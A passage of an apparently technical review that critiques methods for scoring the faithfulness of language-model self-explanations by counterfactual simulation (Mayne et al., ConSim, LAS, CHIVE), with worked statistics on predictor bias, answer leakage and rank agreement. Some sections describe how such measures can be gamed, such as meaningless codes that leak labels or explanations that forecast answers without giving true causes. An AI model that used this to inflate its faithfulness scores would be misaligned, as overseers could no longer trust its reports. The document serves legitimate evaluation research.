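| Gemma 3 27B | 29.9 | 14.5 | 15.4 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.0 | 13.2 | 7.8 | 37 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 | 11.8 | 5.4 | 31 | 23 |

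Mayne and colleagues describe this as a systematic bias that explanations roughly halve. Explanations did roughly halve it for the three weaker predictors, but they reduced it by only about a third for the other two.

For every predictor, explanations removed a larger share of the false changes (predicting a change when the right prediction was "no change") than of all errors. They must therefore have removed a smaller share of the missed changes, or even added to them.

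A predictor that guesses badly will predict many false changes even if it has no bias toward predicting change, so false changes alone do not establish a bias. Without explanations, gpt-oss-20b was wrong on 35.4% of pairs where the answer stayed the same, only slightly more than its 33.1% error rate on all pairs. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were wrong less often on those pairs than overall. Whether these three predicted too many changes in total depends on how common real changes were. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 mini predicted too many if the reference model kept its answer on more than about 53% of pairs. For Gemini 3 Flash, the threshold was about 60%.

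The paper doesn't explain why predictors expect changes that don't happen, but the wording of the prompts may contribute. In the medical examples, the instructions tell the predictor to base its prediction on the doctor's assessment and the difference between the two patients. This draws attention to the one or two features that differ, and a predictor may assume they were changed for a reason.

An explanation can keep a predictor from wrongly predicting that the reference model's answer will change by giving it information about that model. One of the published prompts describes a breast cancer patient with a tumour in the upper-right quadrant of the left breast. The reference model predicts no recurrence and lists lymph nodes, the node capsule, tumour grade, tumour size and radiation therapy as its most important factors. The counterfactual changes only the tumour's location, to the lower-left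 quadrant. The list doesn't include location, so a reader can infer that the answer will stay the same. If it does, the explanation has accurately indicated what the model disregards.

An explanation can also prevent a false change without giving any such information. Several paragraphs arguing for "no recurrence" may make that answer seem secure, so the predictor repeats it regardless of what has changed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues similarly say in their LessWrong summary that any plausible explanation might help by adding context or anchoring the predictor's expectations, and they tested this by swapping in other models' explanations. The false-change rate falls whether or not the explanation gives the predictor that information, so the fall alone doesn't show which happened.

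### How much of the gain false changes could explain

The total gain combines the results from two kinds of pair:

G = uF + (1 − u)R

Here G is the total gain, and u is the share of pairs on which the reference model kept its answer. F is the fall in the false-change rate, which equals the rise in accuracy on those pairs. R is the rise in accuracy on the pairs where the reference model changed its answer.

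G and F are in the tables, but Mayne and colleagues do not report u or R. Rearranging the equation gives R for any value of u:

R = (G − uF) / (1 − u)

R is negative when u exceeds G/F. The fall in false changes then accounts for more than the whole gain, and explanations make the predictor worse at recognizing real changes. This threshold is 0.63 for gpt-oss-20b (10.9 divided by 17.2), 0.65 for Qwen3-32B, 0.67 for GPT-5 mini, 0.73 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.89 for Gemini 3 Flash.

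| Share of answers kept (u) | gpt-oss-20b: points from fewer false changes (total gain 10.9) | gpt-oss-20b: accuracy on changed pairs (R) | Gemini 3 Flash: points from fewer false changes (total gain 4.8) | Gemini 3 Flash: accuracy on changed pairs (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.6 | +4.6 | 2.7 | +4.2 |
| 0.6 | 10.3 | +1.5 | 3.2 | +3.9 |
| 0.7 | 12.0 | −3.8 | 3.8 | +3.4 |
| 0.8 | 13.8 | −14.3 | 4.3 | +2.4 |
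| 0.9 | 15.5 | −45.8 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

If the reference models kept their answers on at least half the pairs, fewer false changes account for at least 79% of gpt-oss-20b's gain. Gemini 3 Flash's gain depends less on reducing false changes. It would still get better at predicting real changes if the reference models kept 80% of their answers. However, u may differ between the two predictors because Gemini 3 Flash's figures cover only the GPT-5 models.

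The published figures give only an upper bound on u. False changes can't outnumber total errors, so for Qwen3-32B, 0.388u can't exceed its total error rate of 0.350. This limits u to at most about 0.90 across the 18 reference models.

The way Mayne and colleagues chose their counterfactuals probably lowers u. For the six tabular datasets, they built each set of neighbouring cases by alternating between cases with the same correct label as the original and cases with the opposite label. A perfectly accurate reference model would therefore change its answer on roughly half the pairs. But the real models' average accuracies on these datasets were between 39% and 68%, and an inaccurate model may keep its answer much more often. The evidence only narrows u to between 0.5 and 0.9, a range that runs from a mild concern to a serious one.

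### A rule that always predicts no change

Explanations can give the predictor useful information even when R is negative. Suppose the reference models kept 70% of their answers. In every 1,000 pairs, gpt-oss-20b would then wrongly predict a change about 248 times without explanations and 127 times with them, while the number of changes it missed would rise from about 83 to 95. The predictor could hardly avoid about 120 false changes while missing only about 12 more real ones without some idea of which changes matter.

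A baseline that always predicts "no change" has accuracy u without using the explanation. It is more accurate than gpt-oss-20b without explanations if u is above 0.67, and more accurate than gpt-oss-20b with them if u is above 0.78. For Gemini 3 Flash, the thresholds are 0.79 and 0.84.

The rule also makes it possible to calculate what an uninformative explanation could achieve. Suppose its only effect is to make the predictor more cautious, so that it replaces a random share s of its predictions of change with "no change". Its accuracy moves from its baseline A towards the rule's accuracy u:

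gain from caution alone = s × (u − A)

To match the observed fall in false predictions of change, gpt-oss-20b would have to replace 49% of all its predictions of change. Caution alone would then add 1.5 points of accuracy if u were 0.7, about a seventh of the measured gain. It would add 6.4 points if u were 0.8, more than half the gain, and would account for the whole gain if u were about 0.89. If u were below 0.67, caution would make the predictor less accurate.

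Gemini 3 Flash would have to replace 31% of its predictions of change. Caution would add only 0.2 points if u were 0.8, and u would have to be about 0.95 for caution to produce the measured gain of 4.8 points. On this calculation, the stronger predictor's gain is smaller but harder to attribute to caution.

These figures are averages, and u varies between reference models. Mayne and colleagues report that Qwen 3 0.6B almost always gave the same answer out of two options. Even if it gave the other answer one time in ten, at most a fifth of the pairs could contain a change, so the no-change rule would be right at least 80% of the time. The five predictors averaged only 69.5% on this model, even with explanations. They saw only one of its answers, so they could not detect this pattern. A predictor that had seen a few dozen answers could have done better by ignoring the explanations.

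Mayne and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried a different baseline, in which the predictor was given only the counterfactual and not the original question or answer. Qwen 3 0.6B had the largest gain in its family over this baseline, although it has the smallest over the usual one. They attribute this partly to how much a predictor can learn from one of the model's answers, even without an explanation.

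False changes could also affect other findings that rely on the gain. Mayne and colleagues asked reference models to state their confidence, and found a gain of 11.9 points at high confidence, 10.2 at medium and 4.5 at low. They conclude that stated confidence predicts how faithful an explanation is. But a model may also be more likely to keep its answer when it is confident, and there would then be more false changes for explanations to prevent. About 90% of the predictions behind these figures came from the three weaker predictors, which are the most prone to false changes.

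The same applies to an experiment in which they varied how many features could differ between the question and the counterfactual. NSG fell steadily as the maximum rose from one to three to five. They take this as a sign that an explanation describes the model's behaviour best for counterfactuals close to the original question. But a model presumably keeps its answer more often when less has changed, so a predictor that becomes more cautious about predicting a changed answer would show the same pattern. Neither analysis separates the pairs in which the model's answer changed from the rest.

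Caution alone is less likely to produce a high correlation, because a prediction that never varies can't correlate with anything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) examines correlational measures of faithfulness, and how far those measures can be gamed, on 75 models from 13 families. Here, the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no data, can compare whether the predictor expected a change with whether one occurred. For gpt-oss-20b, explanations would raise phi from 0.34 to 0.49 if u were 0.7, but only from 0.33 to 0.39 if u were 0.8. If u were 0.89, explanations would lower phi from 0.32 to 0.21, although they would still raise accuracy by 10.9 points.

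### Whether a stronger predictor gives a tighter bound

Mayne and colleagues infer from the false-change results that accuracy with the explanation estimates true faithfulness more closely than the gain does. They argue that part of the gain comes from correcting the predictor's errors rather than revealing the reference model's reasoning.

Accuracy with the explanation depends less on the choice of predictor than accuracy without it, because explanations bring the weaker predictors closer to the stronger ones. On the GPT-5 models, the two groups were about 12 points apart without explanations and about 4 points apart with them.

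But accuracy with the explanation is also less informative about the explanation itself, because it isn't compared with a baseline. The stronger predictors were right 78.7% of the time on the GPT-5 models with no explanation, about as often as the weaker ones were with it. If this accuracy were the measure of faithfulness, a strong predictor given no explanation would score about as well as a weak predictor given a real one. The no-change rule would score u for any text.

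They also state in a heading that stronger predictors "give a tighter bound", but they don't define or derive the bound. The text below the heading adds only that a high baseline leaves less information to extract. "Tighter" can't mean more statistically precise, because the stronger predictors' smaller sample makes their confidence intervals about twice as wide as the weaker predictors'.

On one reading, accuracy with the explanation is a lower bound on what an ideal reader could achieve with the same text. This is correct, and a stronger predictor gives a tighter bound, since 84% is closer to the ideal than 77%. However, an ideal reader might do just as well without the explanation, so the bound doesn't measure how faithful the explanation is.

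The gain could also be read as an upper bound on how much the explanation reveals about the reference model. A stronger predictor makes fewer unrelated errors for the explanation to correct, so its gain should exceed that amount by less. This reading requires that the predictor make full use of the explanation and not already know what it contains. Gemini 3 Flash was still wrong on 15.8% of pairs with the explanation, and some of those errors may have come from misreading true statements. It may also have guessed correctly, without the explanation, how the reference model weighs certain features. In either case, its gain could be smaller than the amount the explanation reveals, and so would not be an upper bound.

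On the GPT-5 models, the weaker predictors gained about 8 points more than the stronger ones. The extra gain could come from explanations correcting the weaker predictors' own mistakes, or from explanations giving them facts about the reference models that the stronger predictors had already worked out. The rate of missed changes would help distinguish these possibilities. If explanations also made the weaker predictors better at recognizing real changes, extra caution could not fully explain their gain.

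## How task knowledge and leaked answers distort the score

A predictor can correctly predict the reference model's answer without learning how that model reaches it. It may answer the question itself, which works whenever the two models would agree, or it may find the reference model's answer written in the explanation. A predictor that can already do the task has high accuracy without the explanation, so the explanation can add little. A leaked answer raises accuracy only when the predictor sees the explanation, so it can directly increase the measured gain from the explanation.

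### The ConSim protocol

Much of the evidence on task-solving comes from ConSim, a protocol that Poché, Jacovi and colleagues introduced in *ConSim* (2025) to compare explanations of text classifiers. The reference model might be a small network that reads a short biography and names the person's profession. The test has three phases:

1. The predictor reads a description of the task. In some conditions it also gets a general explanation of the classifier, such as a list of concepts that count for or against each profession.
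2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's answers, in some conditions with an explanation of each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers to 20 new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of these predictions that match the classifier's answers. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a predictor that ignores the classifier and always gives the true answer will score 95%. Poché and colleagues therefore chose the texts so that the classifier classified half of them correctly.

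Explanations made no significant difference when the predictor, GPT-4o-mini, could see the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that the predictor was doing the classification itself, without using the concepts.

A follow-up study from September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examines this suspicion on six datasets of biographies, news articles, film reviews and emotional messages. It covers three types of explanation. *Concepts* are patterns in the classifier's internal activity, described by the words that activate them most. *Attributions* show how much each word contributed to an answer. *Rationales* are written justifications, here generated by a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B. The classifiers output only a label, so none of these are self-explanations, and the results are evidence about the test rather than about how faithfully language models explain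 themselves.

The table shows how explanations changed the scores of four predictors, compared with matching prompts without explanations. The study tested concepts in three prompt formats.

| Predictor | Concepts | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher in all three formats | Higher | No significant difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher in two of three | No significant difference | No significant difference |
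| Phi-4 | Higher in all three | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lower in two of three | Lower | Lower |

The first three predictors averaged about 64% to 68% in every condition, and concepts generally added only one to three points. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four as measured by agreement with the classifiers, did best when given examples and no explanations.

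Mayne and colleagues found the opposite, with weaker predictors gaining the most from explanations. The tasks may account for the difference. A ConSim predictor has to work out a pattern from 20 explained examples and apply it to a new text, and the explanations may confuse a weak predictor more than they help it.

### Scoring 0.7 without seeing the classifier's answers

One baseline in the 2026 study gave the predictor only the task description and the class names. Without any examples, classifier answers or explanations, the predictor still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

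Since half of the classifier's answers are correct and half are errors, the score is:

score = ½ × (share of correct answers matched) + ½ × (share of errors matched)

A predictor that always gives the true label matches all of the model's correct answers and none of its errors, so it scores 0.5. To reach 0.7, a predictor must match at least 40% of the errors, even if it matches every correct answer, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. If it matches only 90% of the correct answers, it must match 50% of the errors.

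A predictor that only solved the task perfectly therefore could not score 0.7 on these samples. To score that high, it must make many of the classifier's mistakes, although it has never seen one. An ambiguous text may mislead both models in the same way. Some of the dataset's labels may also be wrong, and both models could be giving the better answer. Either way, the predictor matches the classifier because the two models judge texts alike, without having learned anything about this classifier in particular.

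On the IMDB film reviews, the predictors came closer to just solving the task. Without examples, all four gave the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, about what the formula predicts.

Adding explanations rarely changed a prediction. Across the study, any two types of prompt led to the same prediction 77% to 90% of the time, even when one was the baseline with only class names. The content of the explanations also made little difference in one comparison, where predictors had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described a concept relevant to dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against being a dentist. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

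Telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output even where it would disagree did not help either, and scores generally fell. Mayne and colleagues' prompts contain a similar instruction, which the ConSim result suggests may not work.

Explanations helped most on GoEmotions, where the predictor has to distinguish between similar labels such as anger and annoyance. Without explanations, predictors did worse there than on other tasks, which left more room for improvement. This fits the idea that predictors rely on their own judgement when a task is easy, though the small gains elsewhere could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information. The study does not claim to show that predictors ignore explanations.

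Its predictors had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and had almost certainly seen these classification tasks in training. A larger predictor that reasons might be better at setting its own answer aside, but it would probably also have a higher baseline.

Knowing the true answers would have helped a predictor less in Mayne and colleagues' study. The reference models made many errors on the six tabular datasets, so the true answer would often have been the wrong prediction. Shared judgement is harder to rule out as a source of correct predictions. If the predictor and the reference model both overestimate the danger of high blood pressure, for example, the predictor can anticipate the reference model's mistakes without an explanation.

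### Explanations that give away the answer

ConSim withholds explanations in its last phase because an explanation of an answer often contains that answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept the explanations and tried to correct the score. One of their questions asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "exhaustion" among the three options. A model explained that someone running too hard is likely to be exhausted. A reader given that explanation can choose "exhaustion" without seeing the question.

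An explanation can leak the answer and still be good. Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of human-written explanations leaked the answer on one dataset and about 97% on another. They wanted to know what the explanations contributed beyond the leaked answer.

Their predictor, a language model called T5-Base, learned to predict the reference model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor gets the answer right from the explanation alone. They then computed the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two results:

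LAS₁ = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone, for leaking explanations

LAS₀ = the same difference for non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Here is an invented example with 1,000 explanations:

| Explanations | Number | Accuracy with question alone (%) | Accuracy with question and explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
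|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 60 | 98 | +38 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

The ordinary gain is 33.2 points (0.9 × 38 − 0.1 × 10), which mostly reflects the leaking explanations. LAS weights both groups equally, so it is 14 points.

The adjustment also changed the ranking of real explanations. On commonsense questions, the predictor was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% with human-written ones, but the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. The best model overall had a LAS of 10.3 on these questions. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, that model's explanations had a LAS of 6.7 and human explanations had 4.3, but the confidence intervals were wide enough that Hase and colleagues described the two as similar.

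To check their T5 predictor, Hase and colleagues had three of their team make the same predictions on 600 cases. In 159 cases, the explanation turned a wrong prediction by T5 into a right one, but it did the same for the human predictor in only 50 of those. In another 104 of those, it made no difference to the person's result, and the researchers attribute such cases to people being able to predict the answer from the question alone. This is direct evidence that a weak predictor can raise an explanation's score for information that a better predictor doesn't need.

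T5 also missed some leaks. It classed 214 of the 600 explanations as non-leaking, but the human predictors could get the answer from 87 of those 214 without the question. A weak predictor's non-leaking group may therefore still contain many leaks. The researchers selected the 600 cases to cover the different outcomes, so these proportions would not hold for the full datasets.

### Whether averaging removes the leak

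*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) objects that it is unclear how averaging over leaking and non-leaking cases solves the problem. A predictor that can get the answer from a leaking explanation alone will nearly always be right when it also has the question. Under the formula, LAS₁ is then close to 100% minus the baseline accuracy for that group, so it mainly measures how hard the answers were to guess and hardly depends on the quality of the reasoning. Averaging reduces this group's weight to half but does not remove the leak's effect on its score.

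Pruthi and colleagues consider explanations that only give away the label. LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, because there is no non-leaking group, but it can be high if all but one leak. With a baseline of 60%, LAS₁ would be 40 points. If the remaining explanation had no effect, LAS would be 20 points, which is more than Hase and colleagues measured for any real explanations, including human ones. If it corrected a wrong guess, LAS would be 70 points.

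*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) reports a related failure in practice. It compares explanations from a generator given the full input with explanations from one given only the label. The label-only generator could not have described the reasons for a particular answer, because it never received the sentences that the answer was about. Its explanations still had the higher LAS, 0.068 against 0.047. The difference is small, but a measure of faithfulness should have given the other generator's explanations the higher score.

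### Withholding the explanation or removing the leak

Pruthi and colleagues address this by providing explanations only while the predictor is learning. They compare the predictor to a student who studies past applications to a graduate school, along with the committee's decisions and reasons, and then predicts decisions on new applications without seeing the reasons. Reasons that merely restate the decisions would not help the student.

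They tested this with a film-review classifier whose explanations marked a tenth of the words in each review. They also devised a meaningless code that marked the first tenth of the words if the classifier's answer was "positive" and the next tenth if it was "negative". A predictor that saw these marks during the test could read off every answer. When the marks were hidden during the test, a BERT-base predictor trained on 1,000 reviews with the code predicted 82.8% of the classifier's answers correctly. It predicted 91.5% correctly after training without explanations, and 93.9% after training with marks on the words with the highest attention weights in the classifier.

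Pruthi and colleagues conclude that such codes cannot game their test, but the result for their weakest predictor, a small network of an older design, is less reassuring. After training on 4,000 reviews, it was right 71.1% of the time without explanations and 77.4% with the meaningless code. Randomly marked words raised its accuracy to 75.8%, and the best real method raised it to 79.5%. Learning to predict the marks may have helped this network even when they were meaningless. After 8,000 reviews, the code's advantage had shrunk to 0.6 points.

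Withholding explanations also changes the test, so that the score depends on whether many explanations together teach the predictor something general about the reference model. An explanation could be true of one answer but teach the predictor nothing that applies to the next case.

*RORA* (2024) makes a similar objection to LAS, that leakage can be common enough to overwhelm the averaging, and proposes a remedy that keeps the explanation available. It divides an explanation into the part that leaks the answer and the part that doesn't, then makes the evaluating model unlearn the leaking part, aiming to score only the usable information in the rest. This requires the two parts to be separable, and sometimes they aren't. In the marathon example, the whole explanation is that the runner will be exhausted, so removing the leak would leave almost nothing.

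### Why hiding the class names fails

ConSim can also guard against task-solving by replacing class names with neutral labels, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". The predictor may still recognize that a biography describes a surgeon, but it has to infer what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. In the original study, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions when the labels were neutral.

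*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows that this improvement can come from leakage. It adds a baseline called *classes-as-concepts*, in which each concept is just the name of a class. When the classifier answers "surgeon", the explanation is also "surgeon", which gives no information about how the classifier reached its answer.

With the real class names visible, the baseline was useless, as it should be, differing from no explanation by only 0.2 points on average. With the names hidden, it scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best real concept method. It did so because it revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", which let the predictor classify the biographies itself again.

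The best real method was about 11.6 points better than no explanation when the class names were hidden, but no two methods differed by more than 2 points when the names were visible. Most of the extra benefit could have come from words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", which reveal what a label stands for. Removing class names from the explanations would not prevent this, since synonyms and related words give the same information.

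### Leakage when the question changes

Counterfactual simulation prevents the simplest form of leakage because the predictor already has the original answer in both conditions and must predict the answer to a different question.

Sia and colleagues used counterfactuals for this reason, but without a separate predictor. They rewrite the input according to the logic of the explanation and check whether the reference model's answer is consistent with it. Suppose a model judges that a picture supports the sentence "The dog is barking at the girl", and the explanation is that a dog is an animal. The model should then also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The reference model does not receive the explanation, so it cannot copy an answer from it. This measure correctly gave explanations based on the full input a higher score (0.126) than those based only on the label (−0.245). But it applies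 only to tasks with this logical structure, and it depends on another language model to rewrite the sentences correctly.

Reading an explanation that argues for the original answer can make a predictor less likely to expect the answer to change. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports the opposite effect. Its predictors tended to repeat the original answer, but explanations made them less likely to do so, especially when that answer was wrong. One possible reason is that a poor argument for a wrong answer helps a predictor with task knowledge recognize the mistake and work out the counterfactual for itself. If the reference model also gets the counterfactual right, the prediction will match even if the explanation misdescribed how the model decides.

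An explanation can also leak the answer to the counterfactual. A reference model might write, "I would still say no if his blood pressure were high." If that is true, the predictor can copy the answer without knowing the reason for it. The reference model in Mayne and colleagues' test explains its answer about the first patient only, so it would have to anticipate which feature the evaluator will change. Such a statement is still evidence that the model can forecast its own behaviour, which may be useful to someone overseeing it. But a model could forecast its answers correctly, be wrong about what causes them, and still receive full credit under the simulatability gain.

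## What weak predictors miss and where stronger predictors disagree with them

Leaked answers and borrowed task knowledge can inflate an explanation's score. The score can also be too low if the predictor overlooks true information, which may have happened in one comparison by Mayne and colleagues.

### Reasoning traces and short explanations

Many models write out a chain of thought, or *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Mayne and colleagues compared these traces with the explanations written for the user. They used the Qwen 3 models, whose full traces are accessible, with gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash as predictors. The explanations consistently had a higher NSG than the traces and were shorter, averaging 135 words against 722.

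The traces may contain less information about the decision than the explanations do. The prompt asks the model to name the important features in its explanation, while in a trace it may consider many features and drop most of them. Alternatively, the traces may contain just as much information, but the predictors couldn't find it in five times as much text. Mayne and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't test them against each other. If the second is right, a stronger predictor might gain more from the traces than from the explanations.

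Two simple experiments would help. In the first, an evaluator would pad the short explanations to 722 words by repeating details of the case. The padding adds no information, so any fall in NSG would come from the predictor. In the second, a capable model would cut each trace to 135 words without seeing the counterfactual. A rise in NSG would suggest that the trace held information the predictors had missed, although the editing model might also add knowledge of its own.

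The evidence on length is indirect. For eight commercial models, Mayne and colleagues correlated the length of the reasoning trace with whether the explanation helped gpt-oss-20b, and found correlations close to zero (−0.018 to −0.061). Longer reasoning therefore did not produce more helpful explanations. But gpt-oss-20b read only the explanations, so the test doesn't measure how well predictors handle long texts.

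Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning traces that help a predictor. One version of their training raised the score while lengthening the traces from 137 words to 187, so a moderate increase in length does not prevent a higher score. Letting the predictor reason before answering did not make it more accurate. Both results provide little evidence about texts of 700 words.

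### How CHIVE obtains verified outcomes

*Would this change your answer?* provides more direct evidence because it scores the same explanations with predictors of very different ability. Its test questions come from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and looks for its cause by experiment.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function that generates random numbers. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds its second parameter. These parameters have the misleading names "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

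The pipeline investigates such a case in four steps:

1. The reference model answers the prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
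3. The investigator edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. The reference model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every response.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's conclusion, and the pipeline discards weakly supported cases.

The parameter names caused Gemma's mistake, not the surrounding code. Renaming the two parameters "a" and "b" cut its errors from 26 of 30 responses (87%) to 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the program left the error rate similar, at about 93%.

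For each experiment, the predictor then judges the claim that a certain edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The pipeline drops results in between, so chance variation across 30 responses decides few labels.

The labels come from measurements rather than the investigator's written explanations of the cause, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each is a hypothesis that the investigator thought worth testing. A self-explanation that names a plausible but wrong cause may therefore mislead the predictor.

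### Five predictors and opposite results

The researchers trained two reference models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour. The training texts were the investigators' reports, which list the supported causes, the experimental evidence and the hypotheses that failed. Opus wrote the 21,780 reports for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3.5-397B acted as its own investigator and wrote 33,922 reports.

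Five predictors then judged claims from investigations not included in the training, once with only the conversation and once with the reference model's explanation added.

| Explanations | Weak predictors, such as Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B | Strong predictors, such as Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | No uplift | No uplift |
| After training | Better predictions | Worse predictions |

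The pattern was the same for both reference models, even though Gemma 3 12B is far less capable than Qwen3.5-397B but not obviously less capable than Qwen3-8B. Being weaker than the reference model therefore does not seem to have mattered, and "weak" here means weak compared with the other predictors.

In the study by Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, even the stronger predictors gained from explanations.

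### Why the stronger predictors did worse

The paper attributes the problem to the trained models' confident but often wrong claims, which the format of the training reports probably encouraged. In the report on the random-number function, for instance, neutral parameter names raise the share of correct answers from about 13% to about 97%. A model trained on such reports learns to describe experiments and their results, but it has run no experiments when it explains a new behaviour, so any results it cites are guesses.

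Wrong claims explain the harm to strong predictors but not the benefit to weak ones. A simple calculation can produce both. Suppose that the verdict an explanation implies about a claim is right 65% of the time, and that every predictor adopts this verdict on a random 40% of claims. Then:

gain = share of verdicts adopted × (accuracy of the explanation − accuracy of the predictor alone)

A predictor that is right 55% of the time without the explanation gains 4 percentage points of accuracy from it, while one that is right 75% of the time loses 4. The stronger predictor can lose accuracy even if it relies on the explanation no more than the weaker one does, because it replaces some of its own predictions with less accurate ones from the explanation.

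Other figures in the paper fit this account for the larger model. Opus 4.8 judged about 73% of claims about Gemma 3 27B correctly from the conversation alone. The accuracy of the trained explanations is harder to measure, but a test with planted cues gives a rough idea. The researchers added a cue, such as the user's opinion, and asked the model to explain its answer. They counted an explanation as correct if it attributed the answer to the cue when, and only when, the cue had changed the answer. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B's explanations from 59% to 68%. Explanations that are right 68% of the time would help a predictor that is right 60% of the time and harm one that is right 73% of the time. These percentages come from different tasks, so they show only that the account is plausible.

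The account works less well for Qwen3-8B, whose trained explanations did no better than chance in the cue test. On questions about who had behaved badly in a personal dispute, the model attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed the answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not. Explanations at chance level would not help even a weak predictor in this way, so either they were more accurate on ordinary conversations than on planted cues, or they helped weak predictors in some other way.

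General knowledge is one such route. Opus wrote the smaller model's training reports, so that model's explanations after training may include some of Opus's general knowledge about how language models behave. This would help Gemma 3 12B but not Opus 4.8. A stronger teacher isn't necessary, since the larger model was trained on its own reports and had the same effect on the predictors. But the larger model is much more capable than the Gemma predictors, so its explanations could also have given them useful general knowledge.

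Prior knowledge alone can't explain the losses, since it could only reduce a predictor's gain to zero. To do worse with an explanation than without one, the predictor must have acted on false or distracting content. Under-reading may even protect a weak predictor from these losses, because it can't be misled by a detail it fails to apply.

The losses do not prove that training made the explanations less true. In a subset of cases with one clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the researchers checked whether the explanation mentioned the trigger, and all the trained models mentioned it more often than before training. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training reports and the answers. Still, explanations could name the real cause more often and also lower a strong predictor's accuracy because of other, false claims they contain.

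The paper adds that weak predictors may fail to use a mostly correct explanation of a long, messy conversation, while strong ones already predict well enough to leave little room for improvement. It concludes that the test may understate what the trained models learned. The result with strong predictors is still more informative for an overseer deciding whether to rely on these explanations, because the weak predictors' gain shows only that the explanations were better than a weak predictor's own guesses.

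### Strong predictors that react differently

Two equally strong predictors can also disagree. In another experiment, the same researchers gave predictors text about Gemma 3 27B's internal activity instead of self-explanations. Some of the text came from a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes a model's internal activations in words, and some came from a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits the activations into features, each with a short description.

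The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

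The three predictors had similar baselines, and neither tool helped any of them. But the natural-language descriptions barely affected GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, while they cut Gemini's advantage over guessing by almost half. Skill at the task therefore doesn't determine how unhelpful text affects a predictor. If a single strong predictor replaces a weak one, the score still depends on that model's tendencies.

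The descriptions changed Opus 4.8's overall accuracy only slightly, but they made it more inclined to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit did have an effect and rose from 74% to 81% where it did not. The test contained roughly equal numbers of each, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. If more than about 59% of the edits had made no difference, the same descriptions would have raised its accuracy overall. A greater inclination to predict no effect can therefore distort a strong predictor's score as well as a weak one's.

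### What agreement on rank leaves open

Mayne and colleagues use a statistic called Kendall's W to measure how similarly the five predictors rank the 18 reference models. Each predictor ranks the models by NSG, and the ranks that each model received are added up. If the predictors agree, some models have very high totals and others very low ones. If they disagree, the totals are all similar. The formula is:

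W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

m is the number of predictors, n is the number of reference models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if the totals are equal. Five random rankings would give a W of 0.2 on average.

The five predictors agreed far more than they would by chance, with a W of 0.75. Mayne and colleagues also averaged the predictors in groups of four, leaving out a different one each time, and compared the resulting rankings. This gave a W of 0.95, mostly because any two groups of four share three predictors. Even if the five predictors' scores were unrelated, groups of four would have a W of about 0.8. The results for smaller groups are more informative. Groups of three had a W of 0.906 and groups of two had a W of 0.861, while unrelated scores would give about 0.6 and 0.4.

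W doesn't reflect the size of the scores. If one predictor's NSG were 20 points higher than another's for every reference model, the two would still rank the models identically. A high W therefore doesn't support the claim that explanations fix about a third of the predictor's errors.

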